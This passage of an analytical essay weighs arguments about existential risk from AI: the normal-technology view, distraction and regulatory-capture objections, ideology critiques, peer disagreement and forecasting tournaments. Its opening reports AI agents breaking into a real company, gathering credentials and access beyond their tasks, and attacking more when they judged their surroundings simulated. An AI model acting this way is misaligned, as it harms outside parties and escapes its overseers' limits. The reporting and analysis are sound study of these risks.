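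Anthropic produced the best evidence for separating the two explanations. In July it had called its cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the targets were real barely changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. An older model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

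The researchers also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. All three had the same opportunity, so poor security alone cannot explain the difference. (The newer models attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which they were, so the 30 percent may not carry over to real systems.)

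None of these incidents came close to threatening humanity. Anthropic found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned task, and believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four of its cases. At OpenAI, however, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group, which is the closest the incidents come to the resource-gathering that the argument predicts. Most of the evidence also comes from the companies themselves. The research groups METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI breach, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

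So one step of the argument is no longer speculative, because trained systems do sometimes pursue a goal in ways that nobody intended and that harm outsiders. Whether such failures could grow into a permanent catastrophe remains untested. The incidents also weaken the reassurance that Richards and colleagues offer, since a checkpoint helps only if somebody stops at it. OpenAI took almost eight weeks after first seeing unauthorised internet use to link its models to the breach. Nguyen and colleagues set out the dates to hold managers responsible, but they are also good evidence that a well-funded company can miss a warning sign, or see one and carry on.

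### AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society but doubt it will do so suddenly. They first made the case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. "Normal" is slightly misleading, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent species.

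They argue that inventions take a long time to have their effects. Someone has to turn a new ability into a product, organisations have to rearrange their work around it, and regulators have to allow it. Factories took roughly forty years to reorganise around electric motors. On this view, a model that can do a lawyer's work in a test may take many years to change what law firms do, so people will have time to notice problems and correct them.

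The economy has so far behaved much as they expected. The journalist Derek Thompson, who calls the essay one of the wisest things written about AI, points out that employment and wages are still rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked easy to automate. Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (How to Think About Technology, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

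Thompson then asks what happens if the essay is wrong, and worries about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan's answer, in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after the essay, concedes more than their admirers sometimes notice. They wrote in May 2026 that slow adoption was their argument about jobs and never about misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For example, a criminal could use a model to attack a hospital's network today, even if the hospital may need five years to introduce a diagnostic system that uses the same model.

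To deal with misuse, they prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, such as faster repair of software flaws, to restrictions on what companies may release. Nuclear non-proliferation worked, to the extent that it did, because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the leading models within months. This is a serious argument about which policy would work, and someone with a high p(doom) could accept most of it.

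But if attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, neither does an AI system that acts on its own. Hugging Face had not adopted the OpenAI models that broke into it. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it. He put the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down. This is one person's judgment, but slow adoption by law firms is no reason to lower it.

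Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, said that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Narayanan took this possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. The position shifted a little further in November. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation that will try to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, and wrote that they expected AI capabilities to "continue improving quickly".

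They still doubt that the process is close. They argue that AI has advanced very fast on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but much less on open-ended work such as deciding what to investigate and whether a result means anything. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers readily rejected them. This is real evidence, but it will date quickly. The agents were from the first half of 2026, the labs have released stronger models since, and the team plans to repeat the test regularly. Faster progress also might not require good papers, because much of the work of improving a model, such as making its training code run faster, has results that a computer can check.

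Forecasters who disagree about recursive self-improvement are now closer together than one might expect. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo saw a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil saw about a 20 percent chance. Patel, the host, is between them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 but agrees with the sceptics that current models are less productive than they look because they are weak at basic learning.

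Someone who shares Erdil's odds can reasonably call normality the most likely outcome, but a one-in-five chance of its ending within about two years is still cause for concern. Progress in 2026 has therefore shifted the argument from the framework itself to its exception. The title of Narayanan's October interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), fairly summarises the claim still in dispute. Human institutions can slow very capable systems that need them to get anything done, but the institutions' speed matters much less if the systems can get what they need by breaking into computers, or by persuading and paying people.

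### The talk distracts from present harms

In June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement on extinction, Andrew Ng collected objections to it in the letter *Existential Risk?*. In one, the linguist Emily Bender called the doom-saying a huge distraction from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Critics were still making this complaint in September 2026, when Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that safety fears had "completely hijacked" public and political discussion of AI, and that this now happens at least once a year.

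According to Richards and colleagues, the distraction would arise because governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funding goes to whatever people agree is a priority. They compare AI to an asteroid strike, a known threat on which societies spend little because other problems are more pressing. They also fear that rules written with a superintelligence in mind could do damage. For example, a ban on publishing the inner workings of powerful models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also make AI companies harder to inspect and make it easier for them to become monopolies.

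The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits, then said how worried they were about various dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

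That is good evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed stock of worry, but weak evidence about money or legislation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but notes that funding, expertise and the attention of regulators remain open questions. A survey respondent can tick "very concerned" beside every item, but a committee with time for one AI bill this session has to choose, as does a foundation with one grant left. Showing people a few headlines also can't reproduce the effect of three years of news coverage.

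The evidence on institutions is only observational. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Within days, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present effects. By contrast, three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November concerned dangers of the kind the extinction debate had made prominent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviews evidence of this sort and concludes that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", because attention to immediate concerns had held steady or grown.

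Steady or growing attention to present harms doesn't quite refute the objection. Interest in every aspect of AI rose after ChatGPT, and nobody knows how much more attention these harms would have received without the extinction debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Supporters of AI safety have been as quick to guess the opposite. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) asserts that revealing one danger draws attention to similar ones, which is plausible but had no more evidence behind it than the objection did.

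The two kinds of harm may be less separate than the argument assumes. When a *Nature* editorial called for an end to talk of tomorrow's doomsday, Price (2023) asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* why anyone should have to choose between the two. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues against a sharp line between catastrophic risks and the rest. The Hugging Face breach supports this view, because it was a present harm to a real company and is also the best available evidence about loss of control. Better monitoring of agents would help with both, but it would do nothing for a warehouse worker under algorithmic surveillance, who is the kind of person Bender has in mind.

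Nguyen and colleagues make a narrower version of the complaint that is harder to dismiss. They say that words such as "rogue" and "misaligned" draw investigators' attention to the machine's behaviour and away from the managers who restarted the tests. An investigator can avoid that mistake by asking who knew what on 5 July, without deciding anything about extinction.

### The warnings are marketing, or a bid to capture regulation

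In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a company gets the government to write rules that favour it, often by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. Sacks blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups.

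Other critics describe different benefits to the labs. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks OpenAI had simply failed to restrict its agents, and that journalists who panicked about the breach were repeating advertising for how powerful those agents were. Ng's letter quotes a writer at The Atlantic who called AI doom a "decoy". Ng adds that regulators who spend time on stopping AI from launching nuclear weapons have less time for privacy or antitrust rules, which would cost technology companies money.

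If the warnings are advertising, we would expect them to make the product look impressive, come from people authorised to speak for the company, and stop short of alarming customers or courts. If they are a bid for regulatory capture, we would expect the labs to welcome rules on large developers, which can most easily afford to comply, and to press for limits on cheaper competitors.

Some of what the labs say fits the objection that their warnings serve their commercial interests. In its account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI calls its models "powerful, persistent, and collaborative", a description that could also be used to advertise them. It adds that other companies' models, including open-source ones, will soon be comparable. That may well be true, but it would also help OpenAI's case if it wanted lawmakers to restrict models that its competitors give away.

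Other statements are hard to explain as public relations. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with the warning and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Hall says no public relations team would have approved this. Anthropic also replaced a more comfortable explanation of its own incidents, a configuration error in tests that a partner had built, with the finding that its models were reckless and reasoned in a biased way. It admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

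The publicity from OpenAI's breach has also hurt the company. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida, among others. A company trying to frighten people into buying its product would be unlikely to do so in a way that invites subpoenas.

There are limits to how much credit this deserves. Hugging Face had already reported the break-in publicly when OpenAI admitted its part five days later, so OpenAI may not have been able to stay silent for long. Hubinger wrote as an individual, and what an employee thinks may differ from what the company wants. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that talk of misalignment can help a defendant, because blaming a mysterious machine draws more sympathy than admitting that a manager ignored an alarm. OpenAI has, however, admitted to both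 kinds of failure.

The labs' response to California's SB 1047 is evidence against the capture theory. The 2024 bill would have placed safety duties on the developers of models costing more than $100 million to train. It mostly exempted start-ups, so a lab seeking protection from small rivals should have supported it, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then gave it cautious approval. A weaker theory is still plausible, in which the labs want some regulation but resist rules they find too burdensome, as most regulated industries do, including ones whose products are dangerous.

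Even complete proof of capture would leave the danger unexamined. Drug approval costs so much that it favours large pharmaceutical companies, and untested drugs still kill people. Sacks's charge is a reason to read the labs' legislative proposals closely, especially the exemptions, but it tells nobody what an advanced AI system would do. (Why the labs keep building at all, if they believe what they say, is a separate charge.)

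### The concern expresses an ideology

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team, and Émile Torres trace the concern about existential risk from AI to a set of beliefs. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements share some members and donors, and Gebru and Torres think they also share a dream of a technological utopia, parts of which they trace to twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, people who expect AI to bring paradise and people who expect it to bring extinction belong to one movement, and both have persuaded investors that building a machine with general intelligence is the most important project in history.

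Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), tracing today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s. They focus on Vernor Vinge, who imagined a "Singularity" after which runaway machines would either eliminate people or serve them as gods, and they call it "a scandal" that this dream still shapes discussion. Their history is incomplete, since Turing, Wiener and Good had all written versions of this warning by 1965. But Vinge's novels and essays probably influenced the people who later founded labs and forums more than Wiener's work did.

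Even if Gebru and Torres have the history entirely right, that does not show the warning is false, because people reach true conclusions for all sorts of reasons. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single tiny beginning, was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it reminded them of Genesis. The discovery in the 1960s of radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most of them. Lemaître's religion was not evidence for or against his theory, and a reader's opinion of longtermism likewise does not change the records of what Mythos 5 did.

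Origins matter more in deciding which dangers deserve attention first, because that depends on values as well as facts. Longtermism holds that influencing the distant future is a key moral priority. Bostrom has used a figure of 10 million billion people who might live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts this calculation will consider reducing a tiny chance of extinction more important than preventing almost any harm to living people, even certain and severe ones.

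Richards and colleagues compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of eternal damnation makes it rational to believe in God. They are right that such reasoning can justify nearly anything, but the comparison works only when the probability is tiny. A 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone now alive would mean about 400 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Someone who accepts that estimate could reject everything the acronym stands for and still want governments to act.

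The ideology may have had more influence on which solutions people consider. A community that expects superintelligence eventually will mostly ask how to make it safe, and may spend less time on whether anyone should build it. Gebru and Torres think nobody should try. They want engineers to build tools with a defined purpose, which others can test against that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares, who belong to the movement that Gebru and Torres attack, now also demand that the labs stop.

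## Does wide disagreement count against the people who are worried?

People who have thought carefully about existential risk from AI put its probability anywhere from a tiny fraction of 1 percent to 95 percent. They can't all be weighing the evidence well. An onlooker might count this disagreement against those who are worried, because they have failed to persuade their colleagues despite having years to do so. The worried might also take it as a reason to doubt themselves. Since about 2005, philosophers have debated what a person should do on learning that someone equally intelligent and well informed has reached a different answer from the same evidence.

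### How far a disagreement should move anyone

In "Epistemology of Disagreement: The Good News" (2007), David Christensen imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out in her head that everyone owes $43. Another, whose mental arithmetic is just as reliable, gets $45. Christensen thinks the first friend should consider the two answers about equally likely, since she has no independent reason to think the other made a mistake. Adam Elga defended a general rule of this kind in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007). Before comparing answers, a person can ask how likely she is to be the one who is right if she and the other person disagree. If she would say 50 percent then, she should still say 50 percent after finding that they disagree.

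Elga argued that any other rule lets people conclude, without evidence, that they are better judges than those who disagree with them. Suppose two equally good judges watch 100 horse races and disagree about the winner of 20. If one of them always trusts her own eye, she will conclude that the other was wrong 20 times and that she is the better judge, even though nobody has checked a photograph of any finish.

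Philosophers call this the conciliatory view. Thomas Kelly gave the best-known steadfast answer in "The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement" (2005). He held that a person should believe what the evidence supports, and that someone who has reasoned correctly doesn't have to become less confident because someone else has reasoned badly. He also pointed out that whether a dissenter exists can be an accident. A tyrant might have killed everyone who would have disagreed, and the surviving opinion would be no better supported. Kelly later moved closer to the conciliatory view, and by 2010 he treated a peer's opinion as one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. Christensen allows exceptions to the conciliatory view. If one friend announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably assume that the mistake isn't hers.

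*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's proof that perfectly rational people must end up with the same probabilities if they start from the same ones and have common knowledge of one another's rationality and current probabilities. So if people keep disagreeing, at least one of these conditions has failed. The paper singles out the assumption of identical starting probabilities as a problem, and that assumption plainly fails in the AI dispute.

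Suppose that someone who puts the risk at 20 percent and someone who puts it at 0.12 percent do accept each other as equals. They could split the difference by taking the plain average, which is about 10 percent. They could also take the geometric mean of their odds, which are 1 to 4 and about 1 to 832. That gives odds of about 1 to 58, or 1.7 percent. Both methods raise the sceptic's estimate at least fourteenfold. The worried person's estimate falls by about half under the first method and by more than nine-tenths under the second. If the conciliatory view is right, then, disagreement counts against confidence on both sides. It is a serious problem for someone at 95 percent and for someone at one in a million, and it does not justify settling on zero.

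### Are the two sides equally informed?

All of this applies only to people who have reason to regard each other as peers. Elga doubted that people in large, messy disputes usually do. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those questions too, so she never had reason to consider Beth equally reliable on the subject.

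Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found something similar among AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10 percent) replied. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The clusters overlap a good deal. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that these risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both.

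Field also asked how well people knew terms from the safety literature. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research, more than from rejecting its premises.

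The abstract understates how many people had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the share at 21 percent, but in the body of the paper that is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves about 16 percent who knew a little. At least 37 percent had therefore heard of it, and probably more, since the 63 percent includes people who had heard the name.

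The link between knowledge and concern is real but weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and agreeing that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers may also be responsible for part of the link. They made up 9.3 percent of the sample, and their average scores are all multiples of one seventh, so it seems that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always switch AI off, because their average on a five-point scale was 1.29. If all seven knew the term "scalable oversight", leaving them out would raise the 15 percent to above 20. That is still well below 41 percent, but the comparison would then depend on fewer than twenty people who knew the term.

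A correlation also can't show whether learning about safety makes people worried or worried people are more likely to learn about safety. In a small experiment within Field's survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random: an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a vivid account of the near future, or an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Five minutes of reading is very little, so this doesn't refute the idea that sceptics lack information, but it does suggest that supplying the information would not quickly persuade many of them.

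Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, goes further and argues that most AI researchers are the wrong experts to ask. An expert on cement, he points out, is not necessarily an expert on where to put emergency exits. The comparison is fair up to a point, but fire engineers have evidence from real fires, including people who escaped through the kind of exits they recommend. Safety researchers have no such record for the disaster they worry about most. Field's concerned respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others did, so each side can say that the other lacks relevant knowledge.

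Yampolskiy adds that AI researchers have careers and stock options that depend on unobstructed development, which makes it hard for them to accept that their product could be dangerous. That is a good reason to discount some of their reassurance, and an equally good reason to discount some of the warnings from people whose salaries depend on the danger being real.

### Do people worry because they specialise, or specialise because they worry?

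In a 2009 survey of academic philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, nearly three-quarters of specialists in the philosophy of religion accepted or leaned towards belief in God, compared with about 15 percent of philosophers overall. Few philosophers treat the specialists' views as strong evidence that God exists. The specialists may have found good arguments that their colleagues don't know, but most atheists would not choose to spend a career on the subject.

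The same suspicion applies to AI safety. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI safety specialist would be worried with probability 0.9 if the risk were real, because the evidence would be there to find, and also with probability 0.9 if it were not, because few people who aren't worried apply for the job. An outsider who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is real then learns that a specialist is worried. The new estimate is (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9), which is still 10 percent. It would stay at 10 percent even if the outsider learned that a thousand such specialists were worried.

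The result changes if worry depends at least partly on the facts:

| Who is worried | Chance of worry if the risk is real | Chance of worry if it is not | An outsider's 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist who would worry regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Specialist who sometimes changes their mind | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Researcher with no earlier interest in the subject | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

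So an outsider learns more from one convert than from many people who were already committed. Hinton and Bengio, who had played down the danger and whose reputations rested on the technology, belong nearer the bottom row than the top. The outsider would also learn a lot if the specialist in the middle row stopped worrying. The probability of that is 0.1 if the risk is real and 0.4 if it is not, so it would cut the outsider's estimate from 10 percent to under 3 percent.

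Nobody knows which row describes real safety researchers. Selection surely explains part of the gap between them and everyone else, but it can't explain all the concern in the field, because the AI researchers in the 2023 survey who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median of 5 percent as the rest. The calculation also leaves out the arguments and experiments that specialists publish, which an outsider can examine whatever their reasons for taking the job. The top row also applies to engineers at an AI company who would be calm whatever the truth was, if "worried" is replaced with "calm".

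### What happened when the two sides argued

If the two sides disagree because they don't know each other's arguments, a long and well-organised discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried this twice.

The first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, whose track record is on questions that resolve within about two years. They forecast in four stages, first alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after seeing another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for accuracy and for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

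The median AI expert's final estimates were a 12 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 3 percent chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster's were 2.13 percent and 0.38 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants, even the most active, changed their minds. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases, which suggests that some of the answers reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is.

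In comments under the announcement, several participants blamed the format. They had argued in written threads, sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply, and one remembered spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an odd sample, since about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), wrote that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought AI was hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that many participants had barely encountered the case for extinction before, and that a few months of discussing it alongside a dozen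 other topics was too little.

The institute designed its second attempt partly to test these excuses. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents agree to state each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had done well in the tournament. Most of the eleven concerned participants were recommended by Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, or by others in effective altruism. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each person had a video call with an opponent, usually with a moderator.

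They estimated the probability that by 2100 AI would cause either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said that politicians and the public had started to take the risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason independent of the sceptics' arguments. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, so their median rose slightly while their mean fell.

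Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. By the end, people on each side could summarise the other's best arguments roughly as the other side would have put them. The two groups also agreed about a good deal. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88 percent. For a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the concerned participants' was 40 percent. But the concerned participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected it in 2450.

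The two groups were divided by assumptions they held before they formed views about AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is hard, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was readier to follow an argument of several steps. Aumann's theorem assumes that people do not have different starting points like these, and no fact about AI settles which starting point is better.

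The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would shift their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that a model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. Even so, learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant.

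Part of the reason is that someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect a better than one-in-ten chance of later putting it at 1 percent or more, since a one-in-ten chance of 1 percent already averages out to 0.1 percent. People with very low estimates must therefore expect to keep them, which is hard for others to distinguish from stubbornness. Two of the most informative questions were whether superforecasters would change their minds, for the sceptics, and whether respected alignment researchers would, for the concerned. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that participants would take such changes as a sign of surprising new evidence, though each side was still looking to its own experts for that sign.

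It would be wrong to conclude that these 22 people were unusually closed-minded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars who had taken part in such projects, about 34 percent described a change in belief, 24 percent described none, and around 41 percent said it was complicated.

### Who has been right so far

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three on standard tests of language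 models, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent.

This counts against the sceptics, since one of their arguments was that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to kill everyone. It is weaker evidence about extinction itself. Experts working in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, and participants who did better on these short-range questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-range risk than the others. In the later collaboration, the sceptics already expected extremely capable AI within the century, so faster progress removes only some of their reasons for not worrying.

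Superforecasters have since come to expect faster AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeats a question from the institute's 2025 panel about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Superforecasters who answered both times moved from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' median year for AI that outperforms top professionals at most non-physical work is now 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' 2050. The institute has published no matching update on existential catastrophe, so nobody can yet say how much the original gap on that question has narrowed along with the gap on speed.

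The experts' forecasts have also been too slow. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its 339 experts expected much slower progress than the heads of the frontier labs did. On average, the experts gave a 23 percent chance to rapid progress by 2030 and a 28 percent chance to AI staying close to its 2025 level. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before it closed three weeks later, METR measured just over three hours for an Anthropic model. One fast result doesn't show that the lab heads are right about extinction, but it weakens the case for discounting their capability forecasts because most experts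 expect slower progress.

### Two earlier warnings that people laughed at

People who worry about AI like to recall warnings that were ridiculed and turned out to be true, while their critics can point to others that came to nothing. There is an example of each from the 1980s.

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his geologist son Walter and two chemists proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. They had found unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in asteroids, in a layer of clay from the time of the extinction. Many palaeontologists were unconvinced, and in 1985 a New York Times editorial advised astronomers to leave the search for the causes of earthly events in the stars to astrologers. Astronomers who wanted money to search for dangerous asteroids complained of a "giggle factor" in Washington.

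Two developments changed that. In 1991 geologists linked the clay to an enormous buried crater in Mexico. Then in July 1994 astronomers around the world watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks, some larger than the Earth. Before the last fragment had fallen, a committee of the US House of Representatives voted to have NASA catalogue large objects that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA later set a goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and reached it around 2011. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century. The people who gave the warning were right that impacts can destroy most life, and the search they asked for showed that the near-term danger was small.

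The other warning came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he described machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and warned that runaway copying could consume the living world. People called this "grey goo". The software pioneer Bill Joy repeated the warning in a widely read essay in 2000, which Field later used as the older warning in the reading experiment. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, replied that such machines were impossible because the "fingers" needed to place single atoms would be too fat and too sticky. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build things molecule by molecule. They argued in print in 2003 without persuading each other. Smalley also accused Drexler of frightening children. Smalley was a leading advocate of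 public money for nanotechnology, so he had reasons to want people to stop worrying about grey goo.

In 2004 Drexler himself wrote, with Chris Phoenix, that useful molecular factories would not need free-roaming replicators, so nobody had to risk the accident, though someone might still build one on purpose. Two years later a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that no one could reliably predict what such manufacturing would eventually be able to do. The warning faded mainly because nobody built the machine or came close. Smalley may have been right about the chemistry, but no experiment settled the argument.

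People ridiculed both warnings, so ridicule is weak evidence of whether a warning is right. Two hand-picked cases also can't show how often ridiculed warnings come true. They are better examples of what changes people's minds. Other scientists could sample the Alvarezes' layer of clay, and everyone could observe the comet. Drexler and Smalley had only arguments about a device that did not exist, and the concerned and the sceptics were in much the same position in 2023.

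The case for worrying about AI has since become somewhat less like the one for nanomachines and more like the one for asteroids. The systems exist, companies are spending enormous sums to improve them, and some have broken into real organisations while pursuing a goal that nobody intended. But although Jupiter recovered from its comet, astronomers could work out from physics what the same impact would do to the Earth. Nobody can similarly calculate how a break-in at a software company would lead to the end of humanity. The participants in the adversarial collaboration did consider a comparable warning for AI, in which two disasters before 2030 each killed many people and the second was deadlier than the first. The median sceptic gave this a 0.25 percent chance, and would afterwards have put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 1.3 percent.

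## Can a company sincerely fear extinction and still build the technology?

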